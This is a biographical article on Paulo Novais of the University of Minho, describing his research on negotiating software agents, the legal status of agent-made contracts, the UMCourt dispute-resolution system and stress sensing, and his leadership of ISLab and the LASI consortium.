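# Paulo Novais, professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Minho

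## Education and first research at the University of Minho, 1992 to 2005

Paulo Novais is a Portuguese computer scientist who works on software agents (programs that act on someone's behalf with some independence), artificial intelligence (AI) applied to law, and surroundings that sense and respond to the people in them. He is a full professor in the Department of Informatics at the University of Minho in Braga. He leads the university's Synthetic Intelligence Lab (ISLab), part of the ALGORITMI research centre, and coordinates LASI, a national consortium of AI research centres.

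### Degrees and teaching posts

Novais took all his degrees and has held all his teaching posts at Minho. Universidade do Minho's *Mapa de Formação de 2o Ciclo em Informática* (2007) dates the university's first informatics degree programme, a systems branch of production engineering, to 1976. Novais finished his *licenciatura*, the Portuguese first degree, in systems and informatics engineering in 1992. His CV on Ciência Vitae, a Portuguese platform for researchers, gives his final mark as 15 out of 20.

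In 1996 he earned a master's in informatics, specialising in management. His thesis described a multi-agent diagnosis system, in which several software agents work to find the cause of a problem. He received his doctorate by unanimous decision on 25 July 2003, with a thesis whose title translates as "Theory of Pre-negotiation Processes in Electronic Commerce Environments". The CV entry for the doctorate lists no supervisor, so it is unclear whether José Neves, a senior colleague at Minho who co-wrote much of the related work, held that role.

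Portuguese academics of Novais's generation could start teaching long before they had a doctorate. He became a trainee assistant (*assistente estagiário*) in 1992, an assistant (*assistente*) in 1996 and an assistant professor (*professor auxiliar*) in 2003, each time in the year he earned a new degree. An *assistente* is a junior teacher, often still working on a doctorate, whereas a *professor auxiliar* holds the lowest of the three professorial ranks, below associate professor and full professor (*professor catedrático*). In 2011 Novais gained the *agregação*, a title above the doctorate that candidates earn by public examination. He became an associate professor in 2012 and a full professor in 2019.

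His research affiliation in these years is less clear. His CV lists him at ALGORITMI continuously from 1992, but *Memory Assistant in Everyday Living*, a 2009 paper he wrote with Costa and others, gives his and Neves's affiliation as CCTC, another centre at Minho. Neither document explains how the two centres were related, so the unbroken membership in the CV may simplify the history.

### José Neves and logic programming

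Neves founded the AI area at Minho, according to *José Carlos Ferreira Maia Neves*, a profile on the website of the Algoritmi research centre. He graduated in chemical engineering at Coimbra in 1976, then moved into computing with a master's (1981) and a doctorate (1983) at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. According to his CV on Ciência Vitae, his master's was on an interface to Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer derives what follows from them, and his doctorate was on the use of logic programming in databases. He later supervised 27 doctorates, and the AI area grew to more than 70 teachers and researchers across the schools of engineering and law. He is now an emeritus professor. The CV gives 1998 as the year of his habilitation, while the profile gives 1988.

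Neves co-wrote four of the five conference papers that Novais's CV lists for 1998 to 2004, and his influence on their content is easy to see. In 1984 he had published a logic interpreter that handled time and negation in databases, and Novais's negotiating agents would need to handle both.

Neves's projects also included work in law. The ALGORITMI profile lists a Ministry of Justice website, in the news in June 1997, that gave the public access to 18 databases of legislation and court decisions.

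### What an agent must settle before it bargains

A software agent is a program that is given a task, such as buying a product on acceptable terms, and works out some of the steps itself, whereas an ordinary program carries out the steps its programmer wrote. The agent uses stored information about the world and information it receives from other programs. In a multi-agent system, several agents cooperate, negotiate or compete, and they may serve owners with opposed interests, such as a buyer and a seller.

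Around 2000, much of the work on agents in electronic commerce was about price. "Shopbots" compared the prices of online sellers, and "pricebots" adjusted a seller's prices to the market. *The logic behind negotiation* (Brito, Novais and Neves, 2003) argues that this focus is too narrow because such systems treat each deal in isolation, while companies remember favours, form alliances and sometimes give up a profit today for a better position later. An agent that maximises its gain on each sale can therefore leave its owner worse off over many sales. The book chapter appeared in the year of Novais's doctorate and covers the same subject as the doctorate. Its first author, Luís Brito, worked in the same department as Novais.

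Before anyone names a price, the agent must therefore determine whether it may deal with the other party at all, and if so for which product, on what conditions and until when. It must also consider whether it would do better to send another agent and whether it owes the other side something. The three had worked on these questions separately, in papers on the agent's design and on gratitude and agreement in 2000, and on time limits, priorities and delegation in 2001. The 2003 chapter combines this work.

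Its starting point is a distinction between being able to deal and having the right to. Brito and colleagues assume that their agent can trade any product with anyone. What it stores, therefore, is a collection of permissions of the form

`right-to-deal(Product, Conditions, Counterpart)`

and everything else in the theory operates on these.

A conventional logic program treats whatever it cannot prove as false, including a missing permission. In a market, this closed-world assumption often leads to the wrong conclusion, since the lack of any record about a supplier is not a ban on buying from it. The chapter uses extended logic programming, which has two kinds of negation, one for statements the program can prove false and one for statements it merely fails to prove. A query can then return true, false or unknown. In a paper presented in Lisbon, Novais, Neves and colleagues (2003) also gave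 a practical reason for the choice: logic programming is mathematically correct and makes it easier to build a prototype.

If an agent is permitted to trade a product with a counterpart but has no information about the conditions, it stores the permission with a placeholder for them. A special rule prevents the agent from treating the missing conditions as a refusal, and a query about whether a particular set of conditions is allowed returns "unknown".

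Permissions also have dates. In the chapter's example, John has the right to deal with Paul only from 10 to 12 May 2001. An agent can store both a permission and a ban on the same deal as long as their periods do not overlap. The designer can also rank whole bodies of knowledge so that, for example, information about one trading partner overrides information about another.

One of the permissions in the chapter allows an agent to trade product *p2* with counterpart *cp3*, on conditions *c3* and *c4*, from time 0 to time 50. Suppose the product is printers, the counterpart is a wholesaler, the conditions are payment and delivery terms, and time is measured in days. If the agent checks on day 10 whether it may buy, the answer is true. On day 60 the answer is false, because the permission has expired. If it checks whether it may buy scanners, for which it has neither a permission nor a ban,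 the answer is "unknown". A designer can decide what should happen in that case, perhaps asking the owner, instead of having the program refuse a good offer. The published rules cover expired permissions but assign no value to expired bans.

### Delegation, gratitude and agreement

After permissions, the chapter covers relations between agents. In delegation, an agent passes a negotiation to a proxy, which may be worthwhile because the proxy has better connections. The agent must have the right to make the deal itself and the right to deal with the proxy, and the proxy must be able to validly take on the right to deal with the final counterpart.

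The worked example tests the last of these. An agent tries to delegate a deal to a proxy that has 900 units of money. The delegation correctly fails, because a restriction requires the proxy to have 1,000 before it may add anything to its knowledge. But when Brito and colleagues repeat the query with the product and conditions left open, they report as a valid answer the same product and conditions that the system has just refused. The two results contradict each other, and the chapter does not comment on this.

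Gratitude sounds an odd thing to program. Here it is a number that records an informal debt, and a debt of this kind may later oblige an agent to pull out of a negotiation when its creditor asks. It can arise from a gift. It can also arise when a competitor withdraws in return for compensation, and in that case the formula is

gratitude = (1 − α) × *F*

where *F* is the gain the agent expects from the deal and α is the share of it that the agent pays to the competitor. If the expected gain is 100 and the agent hands over 30 per cent, a debt of 70 remains. Adding up what an agent owes to all the others gives its total debt, which Brito and colleagues say must stay below what it expects to earn from future dealings.

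Agreement is a vote. Each agent gives an opinion, the system weights the opinions, and the majority wins. The weights change with each agent's record:

*w*(*t*) = β·*w*(*t* − 1) + (1 − β)·*c*(*t*)

Here *w* is the agent's weight, *c* measures how well its latest judgement matched the value actually reached, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the past counts. With a higher β, an occasional wrong judgement lowers the weight less. For example, if an agent with a weight of 0.8 makes a completely wrong judgement, so that *c* is 0, its weight falls to 0.72 when β is 0.9 and to 0.4 when β is 0.5.

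All this assumes that the agents report their opinions honestly, which is reasonable within one company but much less so in an open market. For open markets, the chapter calls for voting in several rounds, typically with at least 3*m* + 1 truthful agents for every *m* untruthful ones, so one untruthful agent requires at least four truthful ones.

The usefulness of the numbers depends on where they come from, but the chapter offers no method for choosing α or β or for forecasting gains. It shows that a programmer could write such considerations down precisely enough for a machine to use them, but it reports no trial with real buyers and sellers and leaves open whether agents that used them would trade better.

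### From permission to argument

Once an agent has established that it may deal, it can start bargaining, which in this theory means exchanging reasons as well as prices. If an agent gives a reason when it rejects an offer, the other side learns more about what kind of offer might succeed, and the two may reach acceptable terms sooner.

The chapter defines an argument as a sequence of rules in which every premise is the conclusion of an earlier rule. One agent can attack another's argument by contradicting its conclusion or one of its premises. But agents do not share all their knowledge. If a seller's agent reports that it once sold the same item for a certain sum, the buyer's agent cannot show that this is false. Brito and colleagues call such knowledge "local", and when an argument rests on it, they refer to a "probable conflict" rather than an attack.

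They illustrate the scheme with a dispute over the price of one product. Three figures are in play:

| Source of the price | Price |
|---|---|
| Agent E's own experience | 143 |
| The market | 147 |
| General knowledge | 150 |

Both agents rank market information above experience, and experience above general knowledge. Agent E argues for 143 because its experience outranks the general figure. Agent F replies with 147, citing market information, and wins because its argument uses the higher-ranking rule.

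The example makes the procedure easy to follow but fits the definitions badly. E's figure comes from its own experience, which looks like local knowledge. The chapter's rule should therefore prevent an attack on the conclusion, and so prevent F's clear victory. A practical system would need to give priority either to the principle that nobody can refute a private experience or to the principle that a shared ranking settles the matter regardless.

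Novais kept developing the approach after his doctorate. Novais, Analide and colleagues (2004) proposed reputation as one factor in an agent's decision about how far to trust a negotiating partner. In *Pre-argumentative reasoning*, Novais, Brito and Neves (2005) returned to time, priority, delegation, gratitude and agreement and linked them to pre-contract negotiation. This is a protocol, a fixed set of rules for exchanging messages, that lets agents send proposals, counter-proposals, criticisms, justifications and explanations, and adjust the contract's terms to what each has in its knowledge base. If the protocol succeeds, the two programs agree on the terms of a contract, but whether it binds the people behind them is a legal question as well as a technical one.

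## Research on law and on responsive environments, 2006 to 2018

### Whom a contract binds when software makes it

When two programs agree on a price, someone has to pay it. Contract law normally requires both parties to consent, but if a company's buying program orders 500 printers that nobody at the company wants, no person on the buyer's side has consented to the order.

Novais worked on this problem with Francisco Andrade, a jurist at Minho's law school, as principal investigator of the project "Intelligent Agents and Legal Relations". His CV on Ciência Vitae has two overlapping entries for the project, which together run from May 2006 to April 2009. Andrade had studied electronic information management at Sheffield and received his doctorate in private law from Minho in 2009. In 2012 he was a professor at the law school and directed its master's in law and informatics. He and Novais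 were still publishing together in 2021, by then on public participation in lawmaking.

*Contracting agents* (Andrade, Novais and colleagues, 2007) compared three ways the law could treat a software agent: as a tool, as a legal person, or as its owner's representative. *Issues on Intelligent Electronic Agents and Legal Relations* (Andrade, Novais and Neves, 2004) had already covered the same options.

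The difficulty arises when a software agent learns and changes its own instructions, because it can then reach a deal its owner never foresaw. Companies' computers had long exchanged orders without this difficulty because they followed fixed instructions. Andrade, Novais and colleagues explain in *Defects Of The Will In Software Agents Contracting* (2008) that in civil law a declaration of will has an external part, the declaration, and an internal part, the will behind it. The agent supplies the declaration, but its owner may not even know that a negotiation has begun.

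The simplest answer is to treat the agent as a tool, so that whatever it agrees to counts as the owner's act. The company would then have to pay for the printers. US and Canadian legislation took this route, and most legal writers accepted it when Andrade and colleagues surveyed them in 2004. This approach puts the risk on the people who control the program and profit from it, much as a car's owner may be liable for damage the car causes. Andrade and colleagues doubt that this is fair, because users cannot anticipate everything a learning program will do and so cannot really have wanted every contract it makes.

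The second option is to make the agent a legal person, as the law does with companies. The agent would then consent in its own right, and the law could limit the owner's liability. But a court would first have to establish what the agent is. Its code may sit on several computers that different people maintain, and a mobile agent can copy itself and has no fixed address. Registration could give it a legal address, and the law could require a bank deposit and insurance. It is less clear what it would mean for a program to act in bad faith.

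The third option is representation. (Andrade and colleagues avoid the word "agency", because a commercial agent in Portugal normally finds customers and leaves the signing to the principal.) A representative makes a decision in someone else's name, and the decision binds that other person. Even a minor who understands the transaction can do this. Andrade and colleagues think software would probably foresee the consequences better than any minor, but software is not a person, and a representative must be one. The company could try to approve the printer order afterwards, but the law would probably treat a declaration by a non-person as non-existent, which would leave nothing to approve.

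They think it more reasonable to treat a program as a messenger, who needs no legal capacity. But a messenger delivers a declaration that someone else has already made, whereas a negotiating agent decides what to offer.

Andrade and colleagues did not choose between the options. In *Contracting agents* they concluded that existing law did not fit such software and that electronic commerce needed a "new but realistic legal approach". In 2004 they had reported an interim solution proposed by the legal scholar Giovanni Sartor, which was to create companies that trade through agents. The company's capital would back the contracts, its address would count as the agent's, and creditors could sue the company.

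The main objection to legal personality for software is that the software has no money of its own to pay with. *Intelligent Contracting* (2007), by Andrade, Novais and colleagues, calls liability the most crucial issue. If the owner has to fund the agent with a limited deposit, the arrangement looks much like a limited company, which the law already has. *Software Agents as Legal Persons* (2004), by Andrade, Neves and colleagues, had already questioned whether personality would be worth the trouble or whether special companies would do. But the 2007 paper also points out a gap in Sartor's proposal to use such companies. The agent is again a mere tool, so the company's "will" may be whatever the program happens to produce. The company limits the loss from a purchase, but nobody has consented to making it.

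### UMCourt and the use of past cases

Novais's next legal project was TIARAC ("Telematics and Artificial Intelligence in Alternative Conflict Resolution"), which he led from September 2008 to February 2012. The project was about online dispute resolution, in which software helps people settle legal disputes outside court. Davide Carneiro worked on it during his doctorate at Minho, which he completed in 2013 with a thesis on an agent-based architecture for online dispute resolution services. According to his CV on Ciência Vitae, Carneiro has been a coordinating professor (*professor coordenador*) at the Polytechnic of Porto since December 2023.

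The project's system, UMCourt, dealt with Portuguese labour law, especially dismissals. *Using Case-Based Reasoning and Principled Negotiation to provide decision support* describes it in detail. Carneiro and Novais wrote the paper with Andrade, Neves and John Zeleznikow, a specialist in negotiation software at Victoria University in Australia. It came out online in October 2012 and in print the next year.

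Novais and his colleagues took from the negotiation literature the idea that people bargain badly when they do not know what will happen if the talks fail. Such people will turn down a good offer if they overestimate their chances in court, or accept a bad one if they underestimate them. UMCourt therefore calculates each side's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA), its worst (WATNA) and its most likely (MLATNA). *Using BATNAs and WATNAs in Online Dispute Resolution* (Andrade, Novais and colleagues, 2010) adds that the party a court would probably favour has less reason to make concessions, so a program that proposes settlements needs information about which party that is.

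The estimates come partly from case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding similar past cases and adapting their solutions. In Portugal, earlier decisions are only persuasive and a judge may decide otherwise, so UMCourt uses past judgments as evidence of what a court is likely to do rather than as precedent in the English or American sense. Each stored case contains the parties' aims, the legal articles they cited, the dates, the steps that led to the result, the result itself and a score for how often the case has helped to settle later disputes.

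The process has four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. To retrieve cases, the system first makes a rough selection, for example of all cases that share at least one legal article with the new dispute. If it finds too many, it narrows the search and tries again. It then ranks the remaining cases by similarity:

similarity = Σ(*w*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ) / Σ*w*ᵢ

Here *s*ᵢ is the similarity on one feature, such as the articles cited, and *w*ᵢ is the weight a legal expert gave that feature. For lists, the system divides the number of shared items by the length of the shorter list. If the new dispute involves three articles and an old one involves four, with two in common, the score is 2/3. Oddly, an old case with a single article scores 1 against any new dispute that includes that article, however many other issues the new dispute raises.

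Carneiro and colleagues also built a faster measure, the cosine of the angle between two lists of ones and zeros that record which features each case has. It gives 0.58 for the same pair of article lists, but it cannot weight some features more than others.

In the reuse step, the system adapts what it has found by replacing names and dates, dropping steps that do not apply, adding any that the new dispute needs, and recalculating the amount of money. In one of the paper's examples, a worker with 5 years of service and a daily wage of 20 had received 25 days' pay for each year of service, or 2,500. For a worker with 15 years of service and a daily wage of 17, the same solution gives 15 × 25 × 17 = 6,375.

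### A worked dispute

Carneiro and colleagues illustrate the legal rules with the example of a worker who wants to end the contract because the employer has not paid the last three salaries. Under article 394 of the Portuguese labour code, failure to pay regularly is a just cause, so the worker may leave at once. Article 396 sets compensation at 15 to 45 days' pay for each year of service, depending on how badly the employer behaved. The total must be at least three months' pay, and it can be higher if the worker suffered greater damage. On a fixed-term contract, it cannot be less than the pay due until the contract ends.

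If this worker also has 15 years of service and a daily wage of 17, on a permanent contract and with no additional damage, the figures are as follows:

| Basis | Compensation |
|---|---|
| 15 days per year (worker's worst outcome) | 3,825 |
| 25 days per year (solution from the past case) | 6,375 |
| 45 days per year (worker's best outcome) | 11,475 |

For the employer, the best and worst outcomes change places.

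The calculation assumes that the worker has already proved the missing payments, which is the hard part in many disputes. If the court rejects that claim, the worker could receive less than 3,825, the supposed worst outcome, so relying on that figure as a guaranteed minimum is risky.

In the revise step, each party sees a chart of past cases, each shown as a dot. The horizontal axis shows how good the outcome would be for that party, and the vertical axis shows how similar the case is. Clicking a dot shows the case's details and why it was selected. The worker can see, for instance, that an attractive result comes from a case that is little like the present one.

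In the retain step, the score of a case rises if the parties accept the proposal based on it and falls if they reject it. After a rejection, the parties can negotiate, try another method or go to court. A court decision then becomes a new case in the database, which takes little work because the parties have already entered everything except the outcome.

### When the parties reject the first proposal

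UMCourt has two procedures for further talks. In mediation, the program publishes the solution from the most similar past case, and each party may accept it, refuse it, change it or propose something else. If only one party makes a counter-proposal, that becomes the next proposal. If several do, the program looks for common ground and moves on to the next past case if it finds none.

The other procedure is for people who cannot or will not make proposals, a group for whom Carneiro, Novais and colleagues (2010) had already presented a mediation tool. The program leads the parties through a past negotiation one step at a time. If everyone agrees to a step, the dispute is over. If only a majority agrees, the program goes on to the next step, and if a majority disagrees, it switches to another past negotiation. This works for three or more parties, but the paper's description of the procedure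 has no rule for a split vote between one worker and one employer, where neither side has a majority.

### Tests and later work

Legal experts supplied 127 decided court cases for the tests. The team limited the law to 36 norms from five articles of the labour code, mostly about employees' rights and obligations. Much of the testing measured speed. The cosine measure was slightly faster than the weighted one, and a remote database slowed everything down. In one sample report, 66 per cent of the preliminary searches, 543 in all, broke one of the search rules, usually by returning too many cases, and the system had to repeat them.

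Students and teachers from master's courses in law and informatics also tried the system by acting out labour disputes. At first, many of the talks failed. Participants from informatics knew little labour law, had unrealistic hopes and could not tell a good offer from a bad one. Carneiro and colleagues report that the parties reached agreement faster and more often after the team began showing them their best, worst and most likely outcomes before the talks. Results were still worse for disputes on subjects with few stored cases.

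This is encouraging but weak evidence. The paper gives neither the number of participants nor the success rates, and nobody's job was at stake. Carneiro and colleagues also treat the agreements' resemblance to the past cases the system had retrieved as a point in its favour. The resemblance may mean the parties had become more realistic, but people tend to settle near figures they have just seen, whether or not the figures are right. A more direct test would have been to hide some of the 127 judgments and check whether the system could predict them. The paper reports no such test and no use of UMCourt in a real dispute.

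In *Using genetic algorithms to create solutions for conflict resolution*, Carneiro, Novais and Neves (2013) used a genetic algorithm to address the shortage of cases. The algorithm produces many candidate solutions, keeps the better ones and combines or alters them to make new ones. They reported that it covered almost the whole range of possible settlements and did not depend on the number or quality of stored cases. They also called it independent of the legal domain. This is true of the search method, but someone still has to supply each domain's rules so that the program can reject unlawful settlements. They were adding the results to UMCourt's negotiation tool.

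Carneiro later returned to the subject at the Polytechnic of Porto, where his CV lists him as principal investigator of the "E-Justice ODR Scheme" project from 2022.

### Ambient intelligence and assisted living

During the legal projects, Novais also worked on ambient intelligence, in which computers built into surroundings such as homes, offices and cars sense people and adapt to them. Ambient assisted living uses this technology to help older or disabled people live independently. Carneiro had also started in this area, with a 2009 master's thesis on simulating and monitoring assisted living.

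Novais's main partners in this work included Ângelo Costa, then a master's student at Minho, and Ricardo Costa, who taught at the Polytechnic of Porto while doing a doctorate at Minho. Their VirtualECare project aimed to use a multi-agent system to monitor people and provide health care services. One part of it, iGenda, became a separate project. It was a calendar for older people with failing memories, and Costa and colleagues described it in their 2009 paper.

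iGenda receives each new appointment as a message with a time and a priority. If the appointment clashes with an existing one, the program compares their priorities and moves the less important event. In the paper's example, it makes room for a health appointment by moving a visit from someone named Rita to the next day, when she is free. If the two events have equal priority, the program prompts the sender to find another time.

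A second module fills empty hours with activities the person enjoys. It chooses partly at random so that the days vary. In a sample run with three activities, their shares were 65, 30 and 5 per cent, compared with intended shares of 70, 25 and 5.

Costa and colleagues tested iGenda by simulation. The scheduling worked, but a simulation cannot show whether an older person would remember more or feel less lonely. They worried that too full a calendar would cause stress. The ranking of events also matters, because Rita's visit may be the most important event of the week for someone who lives alone.

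### Sensing stress

From 2005 to 2008, Novais had already taken part in a project to help people in group meetings, using agents that argue and model emotional behaviour. UMCourt gave research on emotion a practical use. Its two procedures suited different kinds of people, but the software could not detect which kind was using it. In the 2012 paper, Carneiro and colleagues said they were developing a way to infer a party's conflict style from behaviour, for example from whether the party made proposals and whether they were selfish. The platform could then change its method during the talks.

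The group also studied stress. A human mediator who notices that someone is getting upset can slow down or suggest a break, but a website receives only the offers people type. The group wanted to restore some of that context without attaching sensors to anyone. Carneiro's CV on Ciência Vitae lists at least four conference papers on stress from 2012, most of them about conflict resolution. He wrote one, "Stress monitoring in conflict resolution situations", with Novais, Neves, José Carlos Castillo, Antonio Fernández-Caballero and María T. López. He also spent July to October 2012 at the University of Castilla-La Mancha in Spain. A 2013 paper was about the link between stress and how people handle conflict.

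Any such method has to account for differences between people. One person types quickly when tense and another always types quickly, so the software needs a record of how each person normally behaves. That record creates a privacy problem, because a typing or mouse pattern distinctive enough to reveal a change in mood may also identify the user. In 2015, Novais and Carneiro published a paper with André Pimenta and Neves on user privacy and identification in behavioural biometrics.

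Another danger is that one party to a dispute could use stress readings to put pressure on the other. Carneiro and colleagues note that a party can use knowledge of the likely court outcomes in this way, and knowledge of stress would work at least as well. An employer who could see that a dismissed worker was close to giving up would have a strong reason to wait. A platform that measures stress would therefore have to keep the readings from the opposing party. It would also have to tell people that it is measuring their stress, since they cannot notice this themselves.

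From June 2013 to May 2015 Novais led CAMCoF, the "Context-aware Multimodal Communication Framework", and Carneiro worked on it for a year as a postdoctoral researcher. In this period the group's papers moved from disputes to everyday computer use. They covered mental fatigue, students' attention, stress during online exams and a chair that registers discomfort as a sign of tiredness. In a later project, EUSTRESS (2016 to 2018), ALGORITMI and Minho's health sciences institute tried to monitor stress and predict when it would become chronic. Consent is more difficult with students, because the institution measuring them may also grade them.

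Novais's group, now the Synthetic Intelligence Lab, has continued this work using newer methods. His profile page at the Algoritmi research centre lists publications from 2026 on recognising emotion in short vocal sounds and on detecting sarcasm with language models that run locally.

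## Professorship, research leadership and professional roles, 2011 to 2026

Novais had taught at Minho for 19 years when he gained the *agregação* in informatics by unanimous decision in 2011. Academics in Portugal need this title to become full professors. According to his CV on Ciência Vitae, he became an associate professor in 2012 and a full professor on 11 October 2019.

He became head of a research group at ALGORITMI in 2014 and of one of ALGORITMI's research areas in 2016. He also led the national AI association from 2016 to 2019. In 2021 he became coordinator of LASI, of which ALGORITMI is a member.

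### ISLab and ALGORITMI

Centro ALGORITMI, part of Minho's School of Engineering, has more than 500 researchers and twelve laboratories, according to its *Relatório de Atividades & Contas 2025* (2026). The centre dates from 1979 and took its present name in 1992, the year Novais joined. In 2025 its members published 672 works indexed in Scopus, a database of scientific publications.

The centre divides its work into six areas, including industrial electronics, information systems and operational research. Novais coordinated another, Computer Science and Technology, from 2016 to 30 October 2024, according to his CV. His University of Minho home page still listed the post in June 2026, but the CV is more likely to be right because it gives an exact end date.

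He has coordinated ISLab since 2014. The projects he has led since then have moved away from his earlier work on legal disputes and assisted living. One, from January 2020 to April 2023, built models to predict the behaviour of water systems that serve several municipalities. Another, listed for 2023 to 2026, is about reducing the effect of treated wastewater on the rivers and other waters that receive it. He also led Hello (2022 to 2023), a platform against school failure, and a European project on the social engagement of women with disabilities (2016 to 2020). He was a researcher, not the leader, on two projects about intelligent and self-driving cars.

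Novais, José Machado and others at ALGORITMI also built the computer platform for BeE-school, a programme that began in March 2022 and promotes health among children and families at primary schools in socially vulnerable areas. The researchers tested the programme in a cluster-randomised trial, in which whole groups of children are chosen at random to take part. This is a much stronger test than the role-play that Carneiro and colleagues used for UMCourt, although a trial of the whole programme cannot show how much the software contributed.

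According to his CV, Novais has directly attracted over €4 million in grants. The CV also lists more than €50 million in funding for projects between Minho and the engineering company Bosch in which he was involved, but this figure gives little indication of his own share.

ISLab is also involved in a laboratory in Famalicão, outside the university's main campuses. Município de Famalicão's *UMinho cria laboratório Augmented Human Intelligence Axis em Famalicão* reports that ISLab promoted it jointly with an organisation called Humanity of Things. The laboratory's director, César Analide, wrote with Novais on trust between negotiating agents in 2004. Analide said the laboratory aims to spread scientific knowledge about technology, partly to reduce people's fear of it.

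### What an associate laboratory is

LASI, the Laboratório Associado de Sistemas Inteligentes, is an "associate laboratory", a legal status in Portugal. The Fundação para a Ciência e a Tecnologia (FCT), the country's public research funder, evaluates the candidates, and the minister responsible for science grants the status for up to ten years. FCT's *Regulamento de Atribuição do Estatuto e Financiamento a Laboratórios Associados* (2022) defines associate laboratories as research institutions, or consortia of them, with a special link to the goals of national science policy. The government formally consults them when it designs research programmes, according to FCT's *Associate Laboratories*.

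LASI applied under the rules in FCT's *Aviso de Abertura de Candidaturas* (2020). Only research centres that FCT had rated "Excellent" or "Very Good" could take part, and together they needed at least 80 researchers with doctorates. Applicants had to explain how they would support public policy, create scientific careers and bring in money from other sources, especially the European Union. They also had to plan for the number of people with doctorates on permanent research contracts, excluding teaching staff, to reach at least 10 per cent of the centres' researchers with doctorates within five years.

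Centres under an associate laboratory therefore keep their own staff, evaluations and basic funding. ALGORITMI remains a distinct centre under LASI, with its own FCT grant of about €1.016 million for 2025 to 2029 and its own "Very Good" rating.

### LASI's members and its office in Guimarães

LASI gained its status in March 2021. CISUC's *The first Portuguese Artificial Intelligence Associated Lab is born!* (2021), an announcement by one of the two member centres in Coimbra, describes it as the first Portuguese associate laboratory focused on AI. It has 13 member centres:

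| Institution | Member centres |
|---|---|
| University of Minho | ALGORITMI, IPC |
| University of Porto | LIACC, CMUP |
| University of Coimbra | CISUC, CIBIT |
| University of Aveiro | IEETA, TEMA |
| Universidade Nova de Lisboa | CTS, UNIDEMI |
| Polytechnic of Porto | GECAD, CISTER |
| Polytechnic of Cávado and Ave | 2Ai |

These are seven institutions, although the 2021 announcement gives the number as eight. Several of the centres specialise in fields other than AI. IPC works on polymers and composites, CMUP on mathematics and TEMA on mechanical engineering. This range suits the consortium's five themes, which are all fields of application: industry; cities, mobility and energy; health and well-being; infrastructure and a connected society; and public administration.

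According to LIACC's *About us* page, LASI has more than 500 researchers with doctorates and is the largest associate laboratory in Portugal. It also has an unusually large number of member research centres. FCT counts 40 associate laboratories with 100 research centres between them, an average of 2.5 each.

The consortium opened an office in the Guimarães Business and Innovation Centre on 19 October, probably in 2021, 2022 or 2023. The University of Minho School of Engineering's account of the ceremony, *Inauguration of the Associated Laboratory for Intelligent Systems*, gives no year, but 19 October fell on a weekend in 2024 and 2025.

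Novais told the audience that in every sector of human life people regard AI as the decisive factor in adding value and raising productivity. The account gives no evidence for this strong claim. He described LASI as a network that brings together whatever skills a project needs, and the office as "a bridge between LASI and civil society", with no laboratories of its own. He liked that the office's neighbours included business associations, a hotel association and a foundation that works against AIDS, because he thought contact with such organisations enriches research.

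In October 2025 Guimarães also became home to the Portuguese hub of CAIRNE, a European confederation of AI research laboratories that was founded in 2018 and has its headquarters in The Hague. Novais coordinates the hub, and Manuel Rodrigues of ALGORITMI is the national contact. The confederation has more than 27,000 members from 487 institutions in 39 countries, according to the University of Minho School of Engineering's *European AI research network establishes hub in Guimarães*. Novais called the hub "a decisive step" that would speed up cooperation between universities, companies and public bodies and help attract investors. All 13 LASI centres belong to the hub, along with other Portuguese laboratories, so for LASI's members it mainly adds an international connection to their existing network.

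The hub was presented at the consortium's second annual meeting, which LASI held at Coimbra's Faculty of Medicine on 17 October (LASI, 2025).

### LASI since the end of its first grant

The 2020 call offered associate laboratory status for 2021 to 2030 but required detailed FCT funding plans only for 2021 to 2025. Novais's CV lists LASI's grant for the same five years, from January 2021 to December 2025, but LASI's status did not end with the grant.

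The funding that followed is harder to establish. ALGORITMI's annual report lists LASI, under Novais's name, as a project with €375,000 from FCT. LASI is fifth in the list of 41 projects, and the seven that finished in 2025 are at the end, so the centre evidently expected LASI to continue into 2026. The €375,000 is probably ALGORITMI's share of LASI's funding. FCT spent €24 million a year on the 40 associate laboratories from 2021 to 2025, an average of €3 million each over the five years, and a consortium of 13 centres is unlikely to have received only an eighth of that.

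FCT's *Plano de Atividades* (2026) lists support for associate laboratories among the purposes of its 2026 budget. In 2025 the government decided to merge FCT with the national innovation agency into a new body, the Agência para a Investigação e Inovação (AI2), which took over as funder in 2026. FCT promised that AI2 would honour its existing commitments to researchers, including multi-year ones. How much LASI receives under the new arrangement remains unclear.

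Novais's CV listed him as coordinator of LASI in March 2026, as did his home page in June and his Algoritmi profile in July. Such biographies can be out of date, as his home page shows, but LASI was clearly still active. ALGORITMI organised the INISTA conference on intelligent systems through LASI in Guimarães from 17 to 19 September 2026, the first time it was held in Portugal. No successor to Novais is named in these accounts.

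### APPIA and other professional bodies

APPIA, the Portuguese Association for Artificial Intelligence, is the national society for researchers in the field, and its main conference is EPIA. Novais was its president from 2016 to 2019. His CV and home page also list him as president of its general assembly, a role that involves chairing the members' meetings, but Luís Paulo Reis held that title by May 2026. The Algoritmi profile lists Novais only as a former president of the association.

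In July 2026 the same profile listed these international roles as current:

| Body | Its work | Novais's role |
|---|---|---|
| IFIP | Brings together national computing societies | Chair of the working group on intelligent agents; member of the AI committee and of the group on AI applications |
| IEEE | Professional association of engineers | Senior member; chair of the Portuguese computational intelligence chapter |
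| IBERAMIA | AI society for Spain, Portugal and Latin America | Member of the executive committee |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Writes international standards for AI | Member |

The IFIP chair is the role closest to his early research. Countries vote in the standards committee, so Novais presumably takes part through Portugal's national standards body.

He formerly coordinated the scientific committee of the "New Talent in Artificial Intelligence" scholarships at the Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation, a private foundation in Lisbon. His CV listed him as the former coordinator in March 2026, though his home page still listed the post as current in June. He has also advised FCT, the European Commission, the national innovation agency and A3ES, which accredits Portuguese degree programmes.

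He is on the editorial boards of *Computer Science and Information Systems*, the *Journal of Ambient Intelligence and Smart Environments* and *Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and has an editorial role with a book series on ambient intelligence. He has helped to chair conferences closely related to his research interests, including PAAMS, on agents and multi-agent systems; ISAmI, on ambient intelligence; and, in 2015, JURIX, on computing and law.

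### Degree programmes and university work

In June 2026, Novais's home page listed him as director of Minho's doctoral programme in informatics and deputy director of the master's in law and informatics, which he helped to found. It is unclear from the page which doctoral programme he directs, as ALGORITMI helps to coordinate two in informatics: MAP-i, which Minho runs with the universities of Aveiro and Porto, and PDINF.

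The master's is directly connected to his research. Andrade, who wrote with him about software contracts, has also directed it, and students and teachers from courses of this kind tried out UMCourt.

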